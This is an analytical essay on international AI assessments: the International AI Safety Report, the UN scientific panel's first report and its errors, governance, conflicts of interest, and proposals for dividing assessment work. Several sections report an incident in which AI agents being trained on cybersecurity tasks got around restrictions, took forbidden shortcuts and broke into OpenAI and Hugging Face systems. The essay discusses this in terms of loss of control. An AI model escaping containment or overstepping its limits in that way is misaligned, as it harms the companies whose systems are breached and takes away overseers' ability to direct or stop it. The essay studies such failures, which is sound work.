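Governments have received the report. Its editions came out before summits in Seoul, Paris and India, and ministers from South Korea, France, Britain and India have written forewords. Kyle (2025), the British technology secretary, sent a copy to the chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology on 29 January 2025. Australia's government publishes the second Key Update on its website.

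It is much harder to show that the report has changed a decision. After the Paris summit, the physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark said that the participants should at least have addressed the report's security concerns, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Knott wrote in *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of seminar slides from New Zealand, that the report was intended to inform the discussion in Paris but did not. These are two brief comments on one summit, and officials may have used the report in ways that outsiders cannot see.

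At the summit in India, Adam Beaumont, director of the AI Security Institute, said that the report was important because it gave policymakers an objective account of the science. He is well placed to judge but not independent, because his institute helps run the report's secretariat. The report has not yet had influence comparable to that of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C, but the IPCC's report concerned a goal that governments had already adopted, and no comparable goal exists for AI.

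In India, Bengio suggested adding a step he thinks is missing between the evidence and the political decision. Scientists, economists and other social scientists would set out reasonable options, including doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. The IPCC already assesses options for reducing emissions in this way. The work would need more economists and other social scientists, and governments would probably object to seeing their own policies compared. They do not approve the text, so they could not delete the comparison, but they could stop nominating people to the panel.

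## The UN scientific panel on AI: a report in three months and a brief on an incident

The members of the UN's scientific panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published a report on 1 July, 120 days later. They covered many subjects that the International AI Safety Report had just dropped, such as bias and privacy. In September they published a short brief on one security incident. Both texts were ready for a major UN meeting, but the panel had skipped some of the checks that older bodies rely on, and critics questioned its independence.

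### What resolution 79/325 requires

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The panel says its mandate requires it to produce an annual summary report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without prescribing policy. It must present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting. It may also issue thematic briefs, short assessments of one issue, whenever it considers them necessary.

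The resolution also provides for up to two updates a year to the General Assembly. The co-chairs gave one on 19 June 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Governments hear about the work through these updates but do not approve the text.

The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI, but this limit is hard to apply to abilities that have both civilian and military uses. The panel interprets it as excluding autonomous weapons and any misuse of chemical and biological technologies that concerns the military. Its report describes how AI models find flaws in widely used software, an ability equally useful to criminals, company security teams and armies. The panel can assess this ability but not what armed forces might do with it, which may be what some governments most want to know.

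### A deadline set by a meeting

The first Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva on 6 July 2026, and this fixed the deadline for the report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the panel |
| 12 February 2026 | The members' terms begin |
| 3 March 2026 | First meeting |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary Report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva |
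| 21 September 2026 | First thematic brief |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York |

Of the 309 days between the resolution and the report, 189 passed before the members first met, while the UN recruited candidates and governments voted on them. That left 120 days for the scientific work.

In his speech to the panel's first meeting, published by the United Nations as *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres told the members that within a few months they would establish their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment. The panel had to decide its methods, priorities and working groups while writing the assessment, whereas IPCC authors start with most of this already decided.

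The next report should be easier to produce. It will inform the second Dialogue, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, so the panel will have about ten months between reports.

### Sixty meetings and no outside review

The panel met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, or about once every two days. Three staff of the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. Nine rapporteurs came from five UN bodies, including UNESCO and the UN human rights office.

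The panel's report is very up to date. Its newest precisely dated source is a news story of 1 June 2026, a month before publication. For the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, that gap was about twice as long. If the next UN report is equally up to date and comes out ten months after the first, the newest evidence in the latest report will be six months old on average, or about 1.7 doublings at METR's recent rate.

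Some of the panel's findings are not recent, despite the late cut-off. The panel reports that AI agents outperform human researchers on certain research engineering tasks of up to two hours, but do less well on eight-hour tasks. It warns that models have improved since these results came out, so the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". Such warnings are useful, and the panel could have attached them to more of its older figures.

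In explaining how it produced the report, the panel describes its own meetings and mentions no outside reviewers. It calls the text a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which means that consultation would come after publication. In a UN press release, however, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called the realities described in the report "independently verified". The panel's members are independent experts, but readers could easily take the phrase to mean that someone else had checked their work.

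The panel did not have time for the full IPCC procedure, because 14 weeks of review would have left it 22 days to write, revise and publish. A shorter review was possible, since two weeks of comments from three outside specialists in each subject would have used about an eighth of the panel's time.

Translation was incomplete too. In July the UN's page offered the executive summary in all six official languages but the full report only in English and French, even though the report warns that AI leaves most languages behind. A delegate who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish could learn the main conclusions but not examine the evidence for them.

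### Broad consensus and open questions

The report's seven subject chapters cover the science of AI; its uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance. A longer discussion of eight themes, such as the concentration of AI development in a few companies, comes before these chapters.

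The members declare a "broad consensus", and none has to endorse every point. This let 40 people from different disciplines agree on a text quickly. But the panel also describes its task as documenting scientific disagreements, and the report does not show which points divided the members. The interim International AI Safety Report included a brief Irish dissent, so lack of time is a weak excuse for leaving such disagreements out.

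The panel is more open about what the research itself cannot answer. It lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies;
- how AI will affect jobs, especially for people starting their careers;
- how much AI helps non-state groups misuse chemical and biological technologies;
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals, which companies do not measure or report in a standard way;
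- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware;
- whether existing governance measures work;
- how people's individual use of AI adds up to effects on society.

The first of these gaps is the best documented. One cautious estimate is that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by less than 1% over ten years. Other forecasts put total output 5–7% higher over the same period. In a scenario where machines do nearly all work, output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. These forecasts measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. The panel also cites a large survey of economists and other experts, who disagreed much less about how fast AI would advance than about how labour markets would absorb it. For a finance ministry, the effect on labour markets is therefore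 the question that most needs research.

Most of the report offers less guidance of this kind. Unlike the IPCC, the panel does not grade its confidence in each finding, so a result from one experiment can appear beside a well-established one in much the same tone. The list of gaps is near the end, so a reader who reads only one chapter may miss it.

### Errors that readers can check

Many of the report's mistakes are in its list of 386 references, where at least 30 works appear more than once. Numbers 130 and 131 are the same paper, about chatbots that flatter their users, and numbers 188, 190 and 191 are the same OECD report. Most likely, several groups compiled their own references and nobody merged the lists properly.

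Most duplicates do no harm, but some make the evidence look broader than it is. The panel cites four sources for its concerns about AI toys and children's development, but two of them are the same Cambridge study. References 345 and 346 have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one entry must be wrong. The panel also cites the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty, for a claim about how countries measure their AI capacity.

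Other slips change the meaning of a finding:

| Subject | One passage | Another passage |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of jobs | Over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945 | Roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 |
| Deepfakes | 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls | Women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography |
| Productivity | AI's contribution will be about 1.2% a year by 2030 | Productivity growth will be 1.2% a year by 2030 |

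The statement about jobs since 1945 generalises an American result, and it appears in the executive summary, the part that officials are most likely to read. The productivity slip could mislead a finance ministry more seriously. The main text attributes all of the 1.2% growth in productivity to AI, but a footnote gives that figure as overall growth, which would include improvements unrelated to AI.

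Some claims also go further than their sources. The panel writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but cites only a blog post by the head of Google. It also reports that a health assistant reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". The only source is a trade magazine article about a product from the Russian company Sber, and the panel names neither the assistant nor the foreign product. An outside reviewer would probably have asked who ran the test and what the foreign product was.

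Even the statement on consensus has the wrong word in it, affirming the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" where they presumably meant "unanimous". None of these errors undermines the report's main conclusions, such as that computing power is concentrated and current safety tests are weak. But a critic who finds a dozen of them in an afternoon can easily use them to attack the rest of the report, as the IPCC's opponents could after its error about the Himalayan glaciers.

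### Where the report prescribes

Despite its mandate, the panel makes several recommendations. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the design of systems that influence people, rather than only the content they produce. Both may be sensible, but they are policy choices. A neutral version would describe what such rules might achieve, their possible drawbacks and what else governments could do.

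The panel's arguments are weaker when the UN stands to gain. It describes a UN-based platform for discussions between governments, AI developers and scientists as "one promising option", and suggests that a Global Fund on AI proposed by the Secretary-General may help countries pool resources. The panel belongs to the UN, so it should have compared these ideas with alternatives. It lists other forums, but dismisses each as partial and ad hoc without explaining why a UN platform would do better.

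If governments had approved the text line by line, they would almost certainly have challenged these sentences. Without that review, the panel needs another way to catch prescriptive wording, such as asking one member to check the final draft only for that.

### The brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The first thematic brief came out 12 weeks after the report. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, is dated 21 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, two months later, on 21 September.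 That was slightly less time than the WHO took to produce its first living guideline on Covid-19 drugs.

The panel used statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and earlier research on how AI agents behave. This is better evidence than assessors usually get about a private company's systems. Hugging Face was the victim and had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, so each company's account could expose gaps in the other's. But outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's records for events inside the company.

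*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, explains how the panel separated its findings from speculation. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It discusses what happened in 2026 separately from what might happen with more capable agents. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but does not take that uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in control.

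This approach is sound because one incident can show that a type of failure is possible, but not how often it will occur or how bad it could become. The brief also stays closer to the panel's mandate than the July report did. It describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and several layers of safeguards, without making recommendations.

The press release is less restrained. It states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with the support of other research. It also quotes Qinghua Lu, a panel member, making the same point twice in nearly identical sentences, evidently because two versions of the quotation were included by mistake.

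The panel published the brief as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, and called it an "advance unedited version". *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford white paper written before the panel existed, had similarly proposed that reports on urgent topics appear first as preliminary drafts and later in final form. The UN promised to post updates at the same address and keep the earlier versions available, so readers can see what changed. At the end of September the page still listed only the original version, and no other brief. Readers can tell from the label that the wording may change, but not which findings are least secure.

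### Objections to the choice of case and the framing

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticised the brief two weeks after it appeared, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They first ask why the panel chose this incident. In their view, it was a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve an AI agent, and treating it as a new kind of risk distracts attention from the company that built and ran the system.

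The panel had said in July that it would write briefs on pressing issues as they arose, so the brief fit its plans. A recent incident with three separate accounts was also a good subject for a quick assessment. But the panel's own list of possible topics began with the environment and child safety, and its July report describes deaths linked to chatbots. In its public statements about the brief, the panel does not explain why it should cover this incident before those topics when, according to the OECD, nobody stole customer data. Publishing its criteria for choosing topics would answer part of the objection.

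The critics object mainly to the framing. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce the rules weakly. They dislike phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is a program for storing software packages) because such wording puts responsibility on the software instead of the company.

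This criticism of the wording is fair, but it does not refute the panel's diagnosis. The panel uses "misalignment" for agents that pursue goals in conflict with what people intended. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut because its training rewards success fits this definition, and OpenAI can still be responsible for the training. The panel even calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident in the press release, but it considers the agents' behaviour the graver concern and gives it much more space.

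Tucker and his co-authors also think the panel treats text written by the agents as if it came from human minds. The brief includes a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour. But it also describes agents that "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of their group. That wording goes beyond shorthand because it attributes a motive.

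Records of the agents' commands and connections are the most reliable evidence here, because they can show a break-in whatever the agents wrote about it. What the agents wrote is weaker evidence, because a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its actions. The panel itself wrote in July that such reasoning is useful only if it is faithful. But the critics are too confident when they treat the agents' messages as nothing more than plausible text. If agents exchange plans and then carry them out, investigators have good reason to study the plans, and they can do so without assuming anything about minds.

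### Liability or technical safeguards

The critics would have put more emphasis on legal liability. They argue that corporate misconduct is reason enough to act, so governments need not rely on disputed claims about human extinction. In the brief, the panel does describe liability as one established way to make companies bear the costs of unsafe activity. It adds that courts would face hard questions about what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one company to pay. It also considers how insurers could encourage safer behaviour.

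The passage seems reasonable as Tucker and colleagues quote it, and a body that is not allowed to prescribe policy could hardly have endorsed liability over other measures. But if a brief examines technical controls in detail and liability mainly through its difficulties, officials will probably conclude that technical controls are more practical. Applying the same questions to each measure would be fairer. Liability may work poorly if nobody can prove what caused a loss, but technical safeguards may also fail against agents that learn to get around them, as the panel warns.

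Neither the panel nor the UN appears to have answered the October article directly. Lu comes closest in the press release, where she calls for safeguards that cover "both the AI itself and the system around it". That system could include the company's security practices, though Lu does not mention who should pay when they fail.

### Donors, staff and conflicts of interest

The critics' last objection, that the panel is opaque, goes back to a July article, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), which examined who funds the panel and who works for it. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain gave money or help in kind, as did the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The panel's report names these four donors but does not disclose how much each gave or on what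 conditions.

According to the same article, the panel had published no declarations of members' interests. Members promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, and UN rules on the conduct of experts apply to them. These safeguards protect against direct orders, but not against the influence of a salary, a research grant or shares in a company.

The panel members' employers, at least, are public. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft among the members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Google competes with OpenAI, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and LawZero's work becomes more important if governments worry about losing control of AI. These ties don't show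 that anyone acted improperly, but recusal rules exist for such situations. The panel should state whether members with such ties may help draft a brief on OpenAI.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, which the panel assessed. According to the article, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper's investigation. This supports the case for disclosure, but it does not prove that donors changed a finding. It is also unclear which conclusion such donors would prefer. The brief embarrasses OpenAI, but Tucker and colleagues argue that dramatic accounts of uncontrollable agents also advertise how powerful the products are. Readers therefore cannot detect or rule out bias from the conclusions alone.

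The secretariat, which supports the panel's work, is another point of dispute. Gill's office, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates it and has policies of its own to promote. Oweke recalls that governments did not want that office to have the job and preferred to draw on several UN bodies. As a compromise, Gill's office is in charge, but some staff come from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. In its September press release, the panel answered that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings do not need UN review or approval.

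That reply addresses formal control but not the less visible influence of staff who organise meetings, raise money and handle publicity. In July Tucker and colleagues proposed a clear separation between the scientific work and the secretariat, pooled funding so that no donor could be linked to a particular report, and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. As existing models, they pointed to the European Medicines Agency, which publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database; the WHO, which discloses interests before meetings and reports; and the IPCC, where a committee reviews confidential declarations.

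Their own article shows that disclosure needs little space. In a few lines at the end, it discloses that Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, that the researchers' laboratory has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation, and that the website publishing the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### What more time would fix

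The errors in the references came from haste, but preventing them would not have taken long. The 40 members could have checked the whole list in two and a half hours each, by taking ten references apiece and spending 15 minutes on each one. One editor with authority over all the chapters could have caught the conflicting figures in a few days. The panel can avoid both problems in its next report without moving the deadline.

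The short schedule, more than the panel's intentions, also explains why the July report had no outside review. Ten months between reports would leave time for a six-week review, so publishing without one in May 2027 would be a choice. The panel did choose to publish the brief in September. The resolution did not require a brief, and the panel could have waited for an edited text, though it would then have missed the world leaders in New York. Publishing early was reasonable for such an important incident, provided that corrections follow.

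More time would help less with the framing. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, made much the same complaint about the July report two months before the brief came out. After another month of drafting, the same members would probably describe the incident in similar terms. Comments from a liability lawyer and an engineer who investigates industrial accidents would be more likely to change the text.

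Tucker and colleagues also criticised the panel's priorities, writing in July that the report emphasised advanced models and catastrophic risk and treated everyday harms and inequality much more thinly. The report's contents only partly support this, since most of its eight main themes concern inequality, concentration of power, human rights or the conditions under which AI is useful. The criticism fits the September brief better. The choice of a first topic will matter less if the next few briefs cover child safety or the environment.

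Even with more time, the panel would depend on companies for much of its evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that it criticises developers for assessing themselves but relies heavily on results from developers or organisations close to them. Some of this reliance is unavoidable because few outsiders can test the newest models. But the panel could mark such sources, as the International AI Safety Report does with asterisks.

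Conflicts of interest have the least to do with speed, because members could complete declarations while they write, and publishing them would not delay a report. Pooled funding is harder because the governments and foundations that provide the money would have to agree to it.

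## One body or two: proposals for dividing the work

The UN panel tries to cover almost all of civilian AI, report every year and stay independent of governments. A year before the General Assembly created the panel, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, August 2024) argued that no single process could meet all the demands on an AI assessment. It proposed a slow, broad UN process with deep government involvement, alongside a yearly report by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report still resembles the proposed independent report, but the UN panel is close to the opposite of the proposed UN process.

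### The argument for two reports

The proposal came out of a workshop held in July 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and an AI governance group at Oxford University. The paper has 24 authors, who do not necessarily agree with every point. It starts by describing an ideal assessment, which would appear at least once a year, cover every important issue with current data, and win governments' acceptance without telling them what to do. The paper then argues that these requirements conflict in three ways.

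A report limited to the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the technology's benefits, including many low-income countries as well as China and France. A wider scope would interest them, but it would slow the work and give governments more to disagree about. Britain and the United States might also complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

Peer-reviewed research omits AI companies' latest data, and vetting that data requires skilled scientists who are free to act on their own judgement.

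That freedom conflicts with the need for political acceptance. Involving governments wins their support but can weaken the text, especially where scientists are uncertain, such as about how likely future scenarios are.

The argument depends mostly on this last conflict. A body could handle a wide scope by recruiting more people, and it could get some company data through an intermediary. But no text can be both subject to government approval and free of it, so Pouget and colleagues want two texts from two organisations.

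The proposed UN process would resemble the IPCC. Each cycle would take several years and cover benefits as well as risks. Working groups would ensure that every country found something relevant to it. The negotiations themselves would be valuable because the same officials meet again in other forums. The paper concedes that this may be too ambitious, since no later body has matched the IPCC's influence and intergovernmental institutions have become more gridlocked.

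An international group of academics would control the separate report. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have little other say. The report would continue Bengio's series with wider participation, long-term funding and a permanent host institution. Pouget and colleagues advise against giving both reports to the UN, because its broad agenda would stretch its staff and its political process could compromise the scientists working alongside it. If only one process were possible, however, they think a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable.

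The plan's assumption that advanced AI needs a yearly report while other subjects can wait several years is doubtful, because fake videos, children's use of chatbots and the job market for junior programmers are also changing quickly. A five-year assessment begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 would still be about a year from finishing.

### Finding a host

The independent report would need an organisation to host its secretariat, and Pouget and colleagues set four criteria for choosing one. The host should be competent, with money, contacts and experience. It should be independent, so that no government or company captures it. It should be robust, so that disputes among its members or funders do not distort the work. It should also be globally inclusive and involve, at the very least, the countries that do most to develop and deploy advanced AI.

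| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. They had technical staff and contacts with developers, but in 2024 they were new, and only ten countries and the European Union had committed to setting one up. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, already produced yearly expert reports such as its *Economic Outlook*, but it decides by consensus. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, usually raises money project by project, so the report could end if a funder lost interest.

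The council's work on Antarctica shows how such a host might operate. Countries with an interest in Antarctic research pay for a scientific committee and set its main directions, and scientists do the work. The arrangement can adapt quickly, but governments are less committed to the results. They have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

The paper acknowledges that its ratings are rough, and the OECD's "mixed" for inclusiveness looks too generous. China belonged to neither the OECD nor the network of institutes, and the paper doubts that either would admit it as an equal, so both fail the paper's own minimum for inclusiveness. That leaves the International Science Council, the candidate with the least secure funding. Later events have also weakened the case for rating the institutes' robustness "strong". The paper gave that rating because the network's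 members were few and friendly, but the United States later declined to back a safety report whose secretariat sits in the British institute.

Nobody has settled the question. The UK government said in January 2025 that talks at the UN and among the safety institutes would inform the choice of a permanent home for the International AI Safety Report. Thirteen months later, according to a press release from the report, its secretariat was still in Britain's AI Security Institute.

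### What could go wrong with two reports

Two reports may contradict each other. Pouget and colleagues suggest a memorandum of understanding in which the UN publicly requests the yearly report and the partners agree how the UN will use it. The two bodies could also give each other observer status, hold joint events and share advisers or staff. But Pouget and colleagues also warn against tying the bodies too closely. The independent report could come out late if it had to wait for a UN decision, and its scientists could lose their independence under pressure to harmonise the findings. The UN should also draw on other sources, or countries with no part in the independent report might reject the result.

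These safeguards clarify who does what, but not what should happen when the teams' findings differ. Forcing agreement would defeat the purpose of having a second team. A short public note explaining whether the teams used different evidence, or judged the same evidence differently, would be more useful to a minister than no explanation.

Governments could also cite whichever report suits them. A country that wants to avoid regulation could choose the less alarming one, and neither the memorandum nor the shared staff would prevent this. But having two reports does offer some protection against governments removing findings. When governments deleted the income groups from the IPCC's 2014 summary, a separate independent report could have kept the finding in public view.

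Competition for people and money is harder to avoid. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late-2024 article on the OECD's AI website that supports the two-report plan, notes that more than 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022 and under 20% stayed in academia. Independent specialists are therefore scarce. Some people are already involved in more than one effort. Bengio and colleagues list Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, two of the 24 people who signed the 2024 proposal, among the contributors to the 2026 safety report.

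UN funding is unreliable. When António Guterres presented the panel's report in July 2026, he complained that member states do not always pay their contributions in full and on time, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the launch. The two AI assessments have so far relied on different governments. Britain supports one, and Germany, Japan and Spain have helped the other. If the organisers of both seek permanent funding, they will probably approach the same few wealthy countries.

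### The Stern Review

Pouget and colleagues argue that an outside report can influence the UN even without a formal agreement. Their example is the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. They write that the UN drew on it, and that this made both the review and the UN's reports more credible and influential.

The Stern Review suggests that a good report from one government's project can reach a global audience, which is encouraging for a series with a British secretariat. But the review was a single study, so it and the IPCC did not have to compete every year. The IPCC was also already 18 years old when the review came out, so the UN had an established process that could take in its findings. The case therefore offers little evidence about what happens when two new bodies publish regular reports on overlapping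 subjects.

### One panel with several kinds of report

In April 2025, Robert Trager, who had helped convene the 2024 workshop, and two other researchers proposed a single UN panel. The plan by Morse and colleagues is best known for its council of 40 states, which would vote on the annual report. It also sets different procedures for different texts, with the aim of reconciling rigour, speed and political support.

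An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write the annual report. Four working groups of the same size would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on the economy and society, access to the technology, and its use for development, bringing the total to 75 to 100 experts. Each working group would publish a report and, six months later, an update, so the panel would produce at least nine texts a year, plus special reports on urgent topics. The working groups could release drafts as soon as they had approved them, and only the annual report would need the council's vote.

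A single organisation can publish both approved and independent texts, which answers part of the case for having two. It could also reuse its quick reports when drafting the slow one, and so duplicate less work than two separate bodies would.

The weak point is that the states on the council would approve the slate of candidates for the expert committee and might advise on the budget. A government could not block a quick report it disliked, but it could oppose the authors' reappointment, so experts who wanted another term might soften their drafts. A separate organisation gives better protection against this pressure.

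Under the plan, nobody with current ties to industry or government could join the expert committee, but each working group could have up to three members with industry ties. Companies and civil society would each have an advisory council. The aim is to use companies' knowledge while keeping them away from the final text. The actual UN panel, by contrast, has employees of large technology firms among its 40 members.

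Morse and colleagues wanted to keep the safety report. They proposed that Britain's AI institute serve as vice-chair of the working group on capabilities and risks, on behalf of the other safety institutes. The group could then time its publications to suit the AI summits, and the two reports could merge later if governments wished.

### Dividing the data from the analysis

The work can also be divided by who collects the evidence and who interprets it. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University describes four arrangements that international organisations already use.

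| Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Existing example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN, for the whole world | IPCC | Can overlook national conditions |
| UN | UN, country by country | Classification of food insecurity, used to warn of famine | Expensive and hard to coordinate |
| National bodies | National bodies, after which the UN combines the results | WHO monitoring of epidemic risks | Uneven, late or incomplete reports |
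| UN | National bodies | World Bank's online climate data | Users may get data without any evaluation of risk |

Fournier-Tombs expected the panel to begin with a global assessment and add national ones over time. Observatories at the OECD or UNESCO could collect comparable data on each country, or national AI bodies could assess themselves and report to the panel. National assessments matter because assessors cannot tell whether a law has reduced a risk unless someone measures the risk in the same way before and after, preferably in countries with and without the law. The panel did begin with a global assessment, and it could not determine, among other things, whether existing governance measures work.

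National reporting would also let governments contribute to the assessment but not edit it, much as states supply radiation data to UNSCEAR. But a government assessing its own AI law has an interest in finding that the law works, and many countries have no AI institute to do this work. Dividing the work also would not solve the problem of private evidence.

### What governments built instead

The two bodies that now exist differ from the 2024 plan mainly on the UN side.

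| | Main subject | Frequency | Governments' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN process, as proposed | AI's risks and benefits | Every few years | Help to write and approve |
| UN panel, as built | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Yearly, with briefs | Appoint members, but do not approve findings |
| Independent report, as proposed | Risks of advanced AI | At least yearly | Limited, such as endorsing the questions |
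| Safety report, as built | Risks of general-purpose AI | Roughly yearly, with Key Updates | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |

The UN panel is independent by design. At the July launch, Bengio argued that when scientists mix facts with people's preferences, "the truth gets distorted", and pointed to the political wrangling over IPCC summaries. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Bengio added that he and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, take an active part in policy debates elsewhere. The same people can therefore hold both scientific and policy roles, which makes the separation harder for a sceptical government to trust.

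Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientific UN process could dilute the discussion of risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. This dilution has not happened so far. The panel's first brief is about loss of control over AI agents, a central subject for the report on advanced AI, and critics complain that the panel says too much about such risks. The warning about legitimacy is better supported. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by a large majority, but the vote did not commit any government to what they later wrote.

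A report can also become more cautious without government involvement. Ressa said at the launch that the panel's text was "the minimum we all agree on", because contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Bengio can settle disputes in the safety report himself, so that report may be able to state an uncertain but serious risk more clearly. The UN report is better evidence of what experts from many countries accept.

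### The overlap and the links

Both assessments now cover cyberattacks, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also covers the environment, agriculture, education and human rights, which the safety report mostly does not. The panel plans more briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues", and the safety report's Key Updates serve the same purpose. Without some agreement, both teams could end up writing about the same records after the next incident.

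Some overlap is useful. If two yearly reports come out about six months apart, officials who always read the newer one will have evidence that is, on average, about three months fresher than if they relied on one. A second team may also catch the first team's mistakes, provided that it does its own checking. Let p be the chance that a team overlooks a given flaw, and s the share of cases in which the second team simply relies on the first:

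chance that both overlook the flaw = s × p + (1 − s) × p²

If each team has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, two fully independent teams would both miss it 4% of the time. If the second team relied on the first in half the cases, the figure would be 12%. These numbers are invented, but the real teams are certainly not fully independent. Besides Bengio's leadership, they share ties to Mila, the research institute he founded in Quebec. Mila reports that several of its members contributed to the UN report, and another Mila researcher advised him on the safety report. Governments should not count agreement between the two assessments as two separate confirmations.

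Bengio and colleagues note that the UN nominates a representative to the safety report's advisory panel. This is the clearest formal link between the two, and it is a small one. In its FAQ on the scientific panel, the UN does not mention a memorandum or observer status of the kind proposed in 2024. It answers a question about whether the panel duplicates other work by saying that the panel fills a gap no existing body addresses, and it does not name the safety report. The claim about a gap is true of the panel's worldwide membership and broad scope, but not of its work on advanced AI.

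Coordination between the two teams depends heavily on Bengio. He can keep them from writing the same thing, and he has already narrowed the safety report partly because the UN panel exists. If he left either post, the teams would lose much of their connection. But his holding both posts gives an official who distrusts him reason to doubt both reports. A written agreement on topics and dates would make coordination less dependent on him, and a different chair for one of the reports would make it more informative when the two reach the same conclusion.

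### Who does the slow work

Nobody now produces the assessment that Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN, in which governments and scientists would spend several years agreeing on what the evidence shows. Ressa told reporters in July that prescribing policy was a matter for the yearly Global Dialogue. All member states can attend, along with companies, researchers and civil society. But the first meeting lasted two days, and the Dialogue's job is to exchange practices and build common understanding. It cannot regulate, and governments do not review the panel's findings and accept or reject them.

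Some governments have moved ahead without such an agreement. On the day the panel published its brief on AI agents, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They also indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body. The brief probably did not prompt the declaration, since diplomats rarely negotiate such a text in a day. Governments can therefore act together before jointly approving an assessment, though these 22 are only about a ninth of the UN's members.

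A slow assessment would matter more if governments began to negotiate binding rules, because they would then need findings that none of them could easily dismiss. They could ask for one in 2027, when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue. They could leave the yearly reports independent and commission a separate, approved assessment of a few questions that change slowly, such as how to define a serious AI incident or what information states should share after one.
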